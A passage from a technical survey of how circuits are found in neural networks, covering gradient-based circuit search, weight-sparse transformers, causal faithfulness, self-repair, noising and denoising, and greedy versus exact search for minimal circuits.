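Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how the choice of units affects the resulting circuits. They studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. These models have 234 to 1,188 units when the units are heads and MLP blocks, and 229,376 to 350,208 when they are MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they used gradients to estimate every unit's effect and kept the top 10% of units as the circuit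 for that example. The circuit for the task consisted of the units in at least half of the examples' circuits.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Additional accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The coarse circuits were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task. Removing the circuit for one task hurt performance on the other tasks almost as much as on its own. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but they varied so much between examples that few neurons appeared in the circuits for most examples. A second way of estimating effects gave the same pattern. Li and Subramani also tested features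 from sparse autoencoders in one model, and the results were similar to those for neurons.

Some of the variation may come from the estimates. For the same task, the coarse circuits from the two estimation methods shared only 23% of their combined components, while the first method's circuits for different tasks shared 56%. The circuits were also the highest-scoring 10% of units, so these results do not establish that minimal circuits would differ as much between examples. But they show that a search over heads and MLP blocks can succeed easily and still reveal little about a particular task.

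### Training a network to have small circuits

Circuit researchers can also change the system by training a new network. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero, gradually reducing the share they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limited the activations, so about one in four is nonzero.

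The models were trained on Python code, and Gao and colleagues looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. The units were individual neurons, single channels of attention heads, and single points where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. To find a circuit, they gave every unit an on-off switch and used gradients to adjust the switches, aiming for good performance with few units. They fixed each switched-off unit at its average activation.

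Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task performance in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The search method was a heuristic that often left in unnecessary units, which the researchers removed by hand from the circuits they studied closely. The 16-fold ratio therefore compares the smallest circuits the method found, which may not be the smallest that exist. If the heuristic works better on sparse models, the true ratio could be smaller.

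The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another activates positively for double quotes and negatively for single quotes. An attention head then finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text to determine whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. The circuit was therefore detailed enough for them to predict behaviour on inputs outside the original task.

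The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They consider it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

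They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. This is early evidence from small models that the sparse circuit corresponds to something in the dense one.

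*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Checking weights one at a time avoids searching exponentially many subsets, but it does not identify which weights are jointly sufficient for a behaviour.

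Gao and colleagues do not prove that sparsity makes the search easier, and having few nonzero weights does not by itself guarantee that it will. The networks in the clique proof are sparse, averaging fewer than three connections per neuron. The search is still hard because every acquaintance neuron feeds the output neuron, which can therefore have a huge number of inputs.

A limit on the number of inputs to each unit would make small local circuits provably easier to find, by a counting argument that Gao and colleagues do not make. A unit can affect the output only through a chain of other active units, so the smallest circuit contains no unit without such a chain. We can therefore build every candidate by starting at the output and repeatedly adding an input of some unit that is already included. If no unit has more than $d$ inputs, the number of candidates with $k$ units is at most

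$$\frac{1}{(d-1)k+1}\binom{dk}{k}$$

This number does not depend on the size of the network, so the search is fixed-parameter tractable in $d$ and $k$ together. For circuits of 12 units with at most three inputs each, there are at most about 50 million candidates. Without the limit on inputs, there are about $2 \times 10^{27}$ ways to choose 12 units from 1,000.

The benefit shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs per unit, the limit for 12 units is about $10^{14}$ candidates. Gao and colleagues' training method controls the share of nonzero weights in each matrix, but some units still have many connections. The six channels in the bracket circuit, for example, have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The argument also leaves out normalization, a step in most transformers that rescales each activation by an amount that depends on many others.

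## What does assuming causal faithfulness buy, and does it hold inside networks?

Instead of restricting the graph, researchers can assume causal faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellation. The PC algorithm relies on this assumption whenever it deletes an edge after a single test finds two variables independent.

### How cancellation hides an edge

Suppose exercise ($X$) makes people eat more ($Y$), eating more raises their weight ($Z$), and exercise also lowers their weight directly. In a linear model with independent noise terms $\varepsilon$,

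$$Y = aX + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad Z = bY - abX + \varepsilon_Z$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Z = b\varepsilon_Y + \varepsilon_Z$, which does not contain $X$. If $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.8$, each unit of exercise adds 0.4 to weight through food and subtracts 0.4 directly.

PC starts with all three edges, finds that exercise and weight are independent, and deletes the edge between them. No test removes the other two edges. Food is now a common neighbour of two unconnected variables and was not needed to separate them, so PC makes it a collider, giving $X \to Y \leftarrow Z$. The output is missing one arrow and has another backwards. It implies that exercise has no effect on weight and that gaining weight makes people eat more.

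Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, point out that the problem would not arise if the variables' order were known. A learner could then test whether exercise and weight are related while holding food fixed, which would reveal the direct effect of $-ab$.

### Near-violations are common

Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, because the direct effect must equal $-ab$. If each weight in a three-variable model lies between −1 and 1, every possible model is a point in a cube, and the models that violate causal faithfulness form a few surfaces inside it. Surfaces have no volume, so a model with randomly drawn weights almost never violates the assumption. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2003) calls this perhaps the most powerful defence of causal faithfulness.

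The defence is weaker when data are limited. With $n$ records, a test cannot reliably distinguish correlations below roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ from zero. PC therefore needs the stronger assumption that every correlation the graph does not force to be zero, including correlations given other variables, exceeds some threshold $\lambda$ in magnitude. Each surface in the cube then becomes a slab with positive volume.

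Uhler and colleagues simulated random graphs of ten variables, each with two neighbours on average. Nearly all models violated the stronger assumption at $\lambda = 0.1$, about 90% at 0.01 and about 70% at 0.001. The last threshold corresponds to roughly a million records.

Violations are more common in larger graphs. For a tree of $p$ variables, the share of models that violate the assumption is at least $1 - (1-\lambda)^{p-1}$, which is 63% for 100 variables at $\lambda = 0.01$. Violations are much more common when there are parallel routes between variables. If one variable affects another through eight separate intermediates, more than 99.99% of models violate the assumption at the same threshold, with only ten variables. Excluding weak effects helps with trees but hardly at all with parallel routes, because strong effects can also cancel.

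These percentages depend on drawing the weights uniformly. They would be higher if most weights were close to zero, and lower if most were close to 1 or −1.

### Weaker assumptions and what they cost

Adjacency faithfulness requires only that directly connected variables stay dependent, whatever else one conditions on. Conservative PC, a variant of the PC algorithm, relies on this weaker assumption but leaves some edges undirected. The change adds little computation, but it also helps little. In simulations by Uhler and colleagues, near-violations of adjacency faithfulness were only slightly less common than near-violations of full faithfulness.

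Another substitute is the sparsest Markov representation assumption. Under this assumption, the true graph has fewer edges than any other graph that satisfies the Markov condition, except graphs with the same independencies. This is strictly weaker than causal faithfulness, but finding the sparsest graph takes a lot of computation. One method builds a graph for each possible order of the variables, using one independence test per pair, and keeps the graph with the fewest edges. Ten variables have 3.6 million orders and twenty have $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. Dynamic programming is faster but still takes exponential time.

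Even this assumption fails in the exercise example. The true graph has three edges, but the incorrect graph that PC returns has only two and also satisfies the Markov condition.

### Deterministic variables

Causal faithfulness fails without any coincidence if one variable completely determines another. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain $X \to Y \to Z$ in which $Y = f(X)$ with no noise. Given $X$, $Y$ is constant and therefore independent of $Z$. As in any chain, $X$ is also independent of $Z$ given $Y$. PC therefore deletes both the $X$–$Z$ and $Y$–$Z$ edges, leaving $Z$ unconnected even though it depends on both variables.

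When some variables are functions of others, there is generally no graph that satisfies both the Markov condition and causal faithfulness. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) show this in *Factored space models*, using the fact that in a DAG, if $X$ separates $Y$ from $Z$ and $Y$ separates $X$ from $Z$, then $Z$ must be independent of the pair.

*On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports this failure in census data on 3,000 people. Two of the five variables were a person's annual income and the same income multiplied by a fixed adjustment factor. PC connected the two income variables to each other but not to age, sex or occupation.

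The paper's own method, DGES, kept edges from income to all three. It first finds the smallest groups of variables in which some variables determine another, such as height, weight and body mass index. It then runs a greedy search over the whole graph, ignoring any independence that comes only from determinism. Finally, it runs an exact search on the deterministic groups and their neighbours, which is feasible if the groups are small. Under the sparsest-graph assumption and some further conditions, DGES recovers the edges among the other variables and the edges that connect them to the groups, but it is not guaranteed to recover the edges inside a group.

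This guarantee is useless for a neural network. Every activation is a function of earlier ones, so the whole network belongs to deterministic groups. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Nafea and colleagues, 2021) traces an older approach to 1996. That approach removes all the deterministic variables before the search, which in a network would leave only the input.

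*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about choosing between circuits, also concludes that no causally faithful DAG exists over a network's activations. Independence tests on activations therefore lack their usual justification. Two neurons could test as independent merely because the test conditioned on the layer that determines one of them.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose replacing the graph with a set of independent factors, such as separate coin flips. Two variables are structurally independent if they depend on no factor in common. Garrabrant and colleagues are interested in applying this approach to neural networks but do not develop the application. The approach may reveal little about a dense network, in which most neurons depend on nearly every part of the input.

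### A similar assumption about circuits

Circuit researchers can avoid independence tests because they already have the graph. But they often take a similar shortcut by changing one component at a time and discarding those that show no effect. This is safe only if every component that matters shows an effect when changed alone. That condition is the nearest counterpart to causal faithfulness in circuit search, since both assumptions let a search discard something after a single test, though the parallel is an inference. If the condition held, 144 runs per input would be enough to find every attention head that matters in GPT-2 small.

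Exact cancellation does not always break this condition. If two heads write equal and opposite amounts to the output, removing either one alone has an obvious effect, so a search would keep both. Redundancy causes a worse error, because it can make a search discard components the behaviour depends on.

### Two heads that feed one component

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which several components can affect another. In an AND gate, the receiving component needs all of its inputs; in an OR gate, any one is enough; and in an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately.

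They built a toy transformer in which two attention heads feed one component, whose input $x$ is the sum of the heads' outputs. Each head normally outputs 1, except that the second outputs 1.5 in the ADDER version. A corrupted head outputs 0. The receiving component outputs $\max(x-1, 0)$ for an AND gate and $1 - \max(1-x, 0)$ for an OR gate.

| Gate | Output with both heads intact | Head 1 corrupted | Head 2 corrupted | Both corrupted |
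|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Noising starts with both heads intact and corrupts one. In the AND gate, corrupting either head drops the output from 1 to 0, so noising finds both heads. In the OR gate, the output stays at 1, so noising finds neither.

Denoising starts with both heads corrupted and restores one. Restoring either head raises the OR gate's output from 0 to 1 but leaves the AND gate's output at 0. Either procedure finds both heads of the ADDER gate.

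A search that leaves each discarded component corrupted, like the method of Conmy and colleagues, does slightly better. In the OR gate, it discards the first head it tests and then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit is faithful, but the order of the tests determines which head it includes.

For the same reason, the smallest faithful circuit needs every input of each AND and ADDER gate but only one input of each OR gate. Chen and colleagues also want circuits to be complete, meaning that removing the circuit from the full model destroys the behaviour. A complete circuit is therefore a blocking set, and the smallest one needs every input of each OR and ADDER gate but only one input of each AND gate.

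To find gates in GPT-2 small, they ran noising and denoising searches. They classified edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. Further ablations on the indirect-object task supported these labels. Removing one OR edge had little effect, removing two AND edges was about as damaging as removing one, and removing two ADDER edges was much worse than removing one.

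The measured share of each gate type depends on the search method. With Conmy and colleagues' method, the three types were about equally common. A gradient method and a method that learns an on-off switch for each edge both found far fewer OR edges, and the switch method also found few AND edges. Some of this comes from the procedure. When two circuits have the same number of edges, each must have the same number of unique edges, which tends to make the AND and OR counts similar.

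The OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function. For example, several heads that detect the repeated name fed one head that turns attention away from that name. AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, so testing one component at a time should detect much of what drives the behaviour, even though it misses redundant parts.

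### Self-repair

Some components change their contribution when another is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They measured each layer's importance both by how much its output directly raised the predicted word's score and by how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

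They expected ablation to show the larger effect because it can also disrupt later layers, but for most layers and prompts it showed the smaller one. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lowered the score of the predicted word, lowered it less. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, could not explain this compensation because the model had been trained without it.

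Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens (words or word fragments) of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so ablating one of them still had a small, noticeable effect. A search with a threshold high enough to exclude unimportant components may therefore miss these heads.

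In GPT-2 small, part of this repair comes from heads that normally suppress the answer. McDougall and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, removed three of the heads that copy the correct name to the output. This weakened the prediction, so two later heads that normally suppress the predicted name suppressed it less, which accounted for 39% of the resulting self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much self-repair works this way. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers moved their activations gradually from the value for the original statement ($\lambda = 1$) to the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). They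 then measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the correct verdict:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the core neurons, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the unit responds to them. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, which opposes the core neurons' signal even when nothing has been ablated. The measured responses were close to straight lines, and lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ predicted the responses at other values with a median error of 9% of the unit's range. A backup that switched on only after a failure would instead produce a flat line followed by a rise.

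Of the 81 later units that the core neurons could affect, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. The researchers selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test also fitted the equation, and all seven were counterweights.

A counterweight makes an ablated component seem less important than it is. If a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 1 in response, removing the head lowers the score by only 2. As in the exercise example, one signal reaches the output along two opposing routes, but here they cancel only partly. A network's weights come from training, which repeatedly produced opposing routes in these models, whereas the volume argument for causal faithfulness treats such opposition as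 a coincidence of random weights.

### Causes that single changes miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In overdetermination, two components are active and either is enough to produce the effect, as in an OR gate. In preemption, one component produces the effect and keeps a backup inactive. Mueller expects ablation to find the main component in preemption but miss the backup. This is true only if the backup compensates incompletely, as Rushing and Nanda observed. If it compensated fully, ablation would miss the main component too.

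When Mueller wrote the paper, nobody had demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model, and he noted that effects in networks are usually additive. Chen and colleagues later found OR edges in GPT-2 small, which are evidence of overdetermination in that model. Mueller also warned that overlooking redundant components could bias research, since some kinds of information may be more likely than others to have several copies.

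Components can also affect one another without affecting the output. In an example Mueller borrows from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

A circuit in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists had a similar gap. It included a feature that represents "the next item in a sequence", but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature. When Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, he found earlier features that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

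### How much does combining noising and denoising help?

Mueller recommends both removing active components and activating inactive ones. Chen and colleagues tested a method of this kind, which scores each edge by the sum of its noising and denoising effects. It needs only about twice as much computation as noising alone.

Removing the combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuits were more complete. They also varied less between random seeds. On the indirect-object task, combining reduced the average difference between two 1,000-edge circuits by about 22 edges with Conmy and colleagues' method, and by about 90 with learned switches. Circuit faithfulness barely changed, except with the gradient method, where noising alone had missed OR gates entirely.

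Combining the two tests still fails in some networks. In the ten-neuron clique network, the output neuron is 1 only if at least three of the four acquaintance neurons are on. If we corrupt one of them, three remain on and the output is still 1. If we start with everything off and restore one, the output is still 0. Neither test detects any acquaintance neuron, yet every sufficient circuit contains at least three of them.

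Perfect backups are also a problem, because denoising misses them. Suppose a backup head copies the right name only when the main head is ablated. Denoising finds the main head, because restoring its activation brings back the name. But the backup doesn't copy the name on the original input, so restoring its activation from that input has no effect. Finding the backup requires ablating the main head first or searching over groups of heads.

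Running both tests therefore repairs the simplest failures cheaply. Nobody has yet measured how often trained networks contain the arrangements that both tests miss.

### Activations the model never produces

Patching combines activations from different inputs, so it may create a combination that the model never produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two neurons whose natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first neuron's value at the rightmost point with the second neuron's value at the top gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that such mismatches are possible unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the neurons. They also found that three common intervention methods moved activations away from their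 natural distribution in practice.

An unnatural activation may switch on a pathway that the model does not normally use. In one toy network, adding the average difference between two classes changes the output from class B to class A, as intended. For one of the inputs, however, the change comes entirely from a neuron that is inactive on every natural example of either class, so the experiment would seem to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses. An intervention can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

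This objection applies to the gate experiments, where an apparent OR gate might exist only because denoising placed one clean activation among corrupted ones. It does not affect the hardness proofs, which define a circuit by its output after the replacement, even if the replacement is unnatural.

Grant and colleagues reply that an unnatural activation is not a problem if it has the same effect on the next layer as a natural one would. For other cases, they add a training penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones representing the same values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the patched activations more natural without reducing the accuracy of the intervention. In small synthetic tasks, a modified version of the penalty also helped interventions work on classes they were not trained on.

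The penalty applies to methods that learn which directions to patch, so it does not directly help when researchers swap the outputs of whole heads. It reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not eliminate it, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful differences from harmless ones. They recommend that researchers report how far their patches depart from natural activations and repeat each intervention in different contexts.

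## What can greedy and exact search guarantee?

Most searches for graphs or circuits are greedy, meaning they make one small change at a time and keep it if the result improves or still passes a test. In causal structure learning, one greedy algorithm provably finds the right graph, given enough data and some assumptions. Greedy circuit searches have no such guarantee in general. For some faithfulness tests, however, a weaker guarantee holds, and an exact solver can sometimes find the smallest circuit.

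### Greedy equivalence search

Greedy equivalence search (GES) starts with a graph that has no edges and changes one edge at a time to raise a score for fit and simplicity. It moves between equivalence classes, which are sets of DAGs with the same independencies. At each step, it can change one edge in any DAG in the current class and move to the new DAG's class. GES first adds edges, each time choosing the one that raises the score most. When no addition raises the score, it then deletes edges in the same way.

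GES needs the second phase because edges added early can be wrong. Suppose $A$ affects $D$ only through three intermediate variables. Each intermediate is $A$ plus noise, and $D$ is the sum of the intermediates plus noise. The noise terms are independent, and $A$ and each noise term have variance 1. The correlation between $A$ and $D$ is then 0.83, whereas each intermediate has a correlation of 0.78 with $D$ and 0.71 with $A$. GES therefore starts by connecting $A$ and $D$, although the true graph has no edge between them. Once $D$ has all three intermediates as parents, the edge between $A$ and $D$ no longer improves the fit, and the second phase deletes it.

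Chickering (2002), in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*, proved that GES returns the correct equivalence class in the limit of unlimited data. The result requires the visible variables to have exactly the independencies of some DAG, which rules out most hidden common causes and violations of causal faithfulness. The score must also be locally consistent, meaning that adding an edge raises it if the edge captures a dependence the graph was missing and lowers it otherwise. BIC has this property for linear models with Gaussian noise, given enough data.

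The proof depends on a conjecture of Meek's, which Chickering proved in the same paper. Suppose every independence that graph $H$ implies also holds in graph $G$. Then $G$ can be turned into $H$ by a sequence of edge additions and reversals, where each reversal keeps the graph in the same equivalence class and every independence that $H$ implies holds in each intermediate graph. Following this sequence backwards shows that, as long as the graph has superfluous edges, the second phase of GES can delete one of them and still have a graph that fits the data.

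This result is compatible with the NP-hardness proof by Chickering and colleagues because the networks in that proof have hidden common causes. When the assumptions fail, GES can stop much too early. In the coin-flip example, neither flip alone is informative, so no single edge raises the score and GES returns an empty graph. *Finding Optimal Bayesian Networks* (Chickering and Meek, 2002) weakens the assumption to the composition property, under which a variable that is independent of two others separately is also independent of the pair. The coin-flip example violates the composition property too.

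The guarantee also does not limit the running time. A deletion must specify what happens to the directions of nearby edges, so the number of possible deletions can grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Selective Greedy Equivalence Search* (Chickering and Meek, 2015) showed that GES can ignore most of these deletions if no variable in the true graph has more than a fixed number of parents, which makes the number of score evaluations polynomial. Densely connected graphs also need a lot of data, because a variable with 20 yes-or-no parents has about a million rows in its conditional probability table. *Statistically Efficient Greedy Equivalence Search* (Chickering, 2020) addressed this with a version of GES that never conditions on more than $k$ variables if no variable has more than $k$ parents.

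With limited data, GES can stop at a local optimum, where no single change raises the score but a higher-scoring graph exists. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (Nazaret and Blei, 2025) ran GES on simulated datasets of 10,000 records. The graphs that GES returned scored lower than the true graphs, so the error came from the search rather than the score. The returned graphs also had too many edges, especially when the true graph was dense.

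Nazaret and Blei's algorithm, XGES, makes any deletion that raises the score before it considers adding an edge. When no change raises the score, it deletes an edge anyway, forbids the search from restoring it, and continues. If the final score is higher than it was before that deletion, XGES keeps the new graph. Otherwise it goes back and tries a different edge. XGES retains the large-sample guarantee, and throughout their simulations it was more accurate than GES and about ten times faster. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) instead changes how GES chooses which edges to insert, but for one of its insertion rules the guarantee requires an additional assumption.

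### Exact search over causal graphs

An exact solver always finds the highest-scoring graph. One method, dynamic programming, uses the fact that every DAG has at least one variable with no outgoing arrows. If we remove that variable from the best graph on a set $W$, what remains must be the best graph on the other variables. The best score for $W$ is therefore

$$\text{best}(W) = \max_{v \in W} \left[\, \text{best}(W \setminus \{v\}) + s(v, W \setminus \{v\}) \,\right]$$

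where $s(v, U)$ is the highest score $v$ can get with parents from $U$. The solver starts with single variables and works up to the full set, so it considers subsets of variables instead of graphs. Four variables have 16 subsets but 543 DAGs.

Memory is the main limit on plain dynamic programming. Storing one eight-byte score for every subset of variables takes about 8.6 gigabytes for 30 variables and 8.8 terabytes for 40, so the method is practical for up to about 30 variables on an ordinary computer.

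A*, an algorithm for finding shortest routes, can avoid visiting many of the subsets. A route starts at the empty set and adds one variable at each step, and its length depends on how well each new variable scores with parents from those already added. To estimate the remaining length, A* gives each variable not yet added its best-scoring parents from all the variables, even if this creates cycles. This estimate never exceeds the true remaining length, so A* can drop any route whose length so far plus the estimate is greater than the length of a complete route it has already found, without missing the shortest one.

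Integer programming uses a yes-or-no decision for each possible parent set of each variable. The solver chooses one set per variable to maximize the total score. To exclude cycles, every group of variables must contain at least one with no parents inside the group. There are exponentially many groups, so the solver adds this rule for a group only when a proposed solution violates it.

The size of problem these solvers can handle depends on the data as well as the number of variables. With 100 variables and at most three parents each, there are about 16 million possible parent sets. Lowering the limit to two parents reduces this to about 495,000. A solver can also discard any parent set that scores no better than one of its subsets, since replacing it with the subset can't create a cycle. If this removes most of the sets, integer programming may be feasible for problems far too large for dynamic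 programming.

An exact solver would have avoided the local optima that Nazaret and Blei found. But with limited data, the highest-scoring graph may not be the true one.

### Greedy deletion in circuits

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), Conmy and colleagues' method, resembles the second phase of GES. It starts with the full computational graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it removes the incoming edges one at a time and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting output distribution and the full model's. If removing an edge increases the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC leaves that edge out permanently. It tests each edge once, so GPT-2 small requires about 32,000 tests. On the indirect-object task, with a simpler graph that did not split each head's inputs, a run took eight minutes on one A100 GPU.

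ACDC's threshold limits how much the divergence can increase at each step, but not the total increase. In a small transformer that completes Python documentation, ACDC kept 34 of 1,377 edges with $\tau = 0.095$, and the divergence was 1.2, about 13 times the threshold. With $\tau = 0.005$, it kept 258 edges, and the divergence was 0.33, or 66 times the threshold. A search that compared the total divergence with a fixed limit would at least guarantee that its result was faithful on the inputs it tested.

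The order of ACDC's tests determines which input of an OR gate it keeps, and it also matters in practice. In a two-layer transformer that repeats earlier sequences, Conmy and colleagues got better results when they went through the heads of each layer in increasing numerical order.

### Four standards of minimality

Hadad and colleagues use a network of six components to compare what different searches achieve. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1. The components compute

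$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

where $\oplus$, called XOR, gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six with XOR. Two equal values cancel, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, leaving $x_2$ as the output. A circuit passes if it gives $x_2$ for every input.

| Standard | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
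|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing one known component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Smallest | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

Every circuit that meets one of these standards also meets the ones above it. The five-component circuit that Hadad and colleagues describe as only quasi-minimal is also locally minimal. Removing $v_1$ gives an output of 0, removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ gives $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and removing $v_4$ or $v_5$ gives $x_1$.

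Greedy deletion therefore removes $v_6$ and stops at five components, whatever order it uses, although $v_1$ alone is enough. The gap can be arbitrarily large. Hadad and colleagues also construct networks with one useful unit and $m$ pairs of units that cancel exactly. Removing only one member of a pair changes the output, so greedy deletion keeps all $2m + 1$ units, although the useful unit alone is enough.

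XGES's method for escaping local optima would work on the six-component network, though this is an inference from the two papers. After a forced deletion of $v_2$, deleting $v_3$ restores the correct output. The same procedure then removes $v_4$ and $v_5$, leaving $v_1$. The method would not help if removing one member of a group did not indicate which others also had to be removed.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes far fewer tests than greedy deletion. Suppose the components are numbered from 1 to $n$ and removed in order. The circuit passes the test when none are removed and fails when all are, so at some point removing one more component must turn a pass into a failure. Binary search finds such a point by removing the first half of the list and running the test. If the circuit passes, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first. It ends with a faithful circuit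 and one component whose removal breaks it. In the six-component network, with the components in their original order, the search returns the entire network after two tests and identifies $v_1$ as indispensable.

| Search | Guarantee | Number of tests | For 144 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | About $\log_2 n$ | 8 |
| One greedy pass | Visits a quasi-minimal circuit on the way | $n$ | 144 |
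| Greedy passes until nothing changes | Locally minimal | On the order of $n^2$ | At most about 10,440 |

A second greedy pass can remove more components because some become removable only after others have gone.

### When a larger circuit always passes

Greedy deletion works better when the faithfulness test is monotone, meaning that a circuit that passes will still pass if we add components. Hadad and colleagues proved that with such a test, a single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit.

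To see why, suppose the final circuit $C$ contained a smaller faithful circuit $C'$, and let $c$ be a component of $C$ that is not in $C'$. The search kept $c$ because the test failed when it tried removing $c$. But the circuit left after that removal still contained all of $C'$. Since $C'$ passes the test, a monotone test would have passed the larger circuit too, which is a contradiction.

Finding a subset-minimal circuit with no size limit is the main case whose complexity Adolfi and colleagues left open. If the test is monotone, running it $n$ times is enough to find such a circuit. When the test concerns a single input and fixed replacement values, each test takes one run of the network.

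Finding the smallest circuit is still NP-hard. The ten-neuron clique network has only positive connections, so adding neurons never turns its output from 1 to 0, and the test is monotone. If greedy deletion first removes the neuron for Ana and Ben's acquaintance, the other three acquaintance neurons keep the output at 1. Those three acquaintances involve all four people, so the search can't remove anything else and stops at nine neurons. If it starts with Dee's neuron instead, it can remove that and then the neuron for Cal and Dee's acquaintance, which leaves the smallest circuit, with eight neurons.

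GES avoids this problem because, under its assumptions, it can stop only at the true equivalence class. A monotone circuit test rules out some dead ends, but subset-minimal circuits can still differ in size.

Components that oppose the behaviour can make a test non-monotone. Suppose heads $A$ and $B$ each add 2 to the score of the right answer and head $N$ subtracts 2, so the full model scores 2. A circuit passes if its score is within 1 of that. $A$ alone passes, but adding $B$ raises the score to 4, adding $N$ instead lowers it to 0, and both circuits fail. Greedy deletion keeps all three heads because removing any one of them gives a score of 0 or 4. Requiring only that the score be at least 2 would not make the test monotone, since adding $N$ to $A$ would still make it fail.

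Conmy and colleagues observed this kind of instability in GPT-2 small. When an early version of ACDC maximized the score gap between the right name and the wrong one, the gap ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 during a single run. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand had a gap of 3.55. With this objective, ACDC never found the heads that suppress the right name. With divergence as the objective, it found them only at a very low threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that included several heads absent from the hand-found circuit.

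### Making a test monotone

Hadad and colleagues also identified a condition that makes a test monotone. The circuit must match the model on every input in some region, for any values the omitted components could take on inputs from a second region at least as large.

Adding a component to the circuit should then make the test easier, because the circuit has to work only for the value the component computes, rather than for every permitted value of that component. If that value was already permitted alongside the others, the smaller circuit must have handled this case to pass the test.

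This argument requires the permitted activations to be closed under mixing. If one input in the region produces some value for neuron 1 and another produces some value for neuron 2, a single input in the region must produce both. The natural activations must fill a box, as in the condition Grant and colleagues found for patches that stay natural. Ordinary networks rarely satisfy this requirement. In a fully connected network, changing one pixel usually changes many neurons at once, so some combinations of values never occur.

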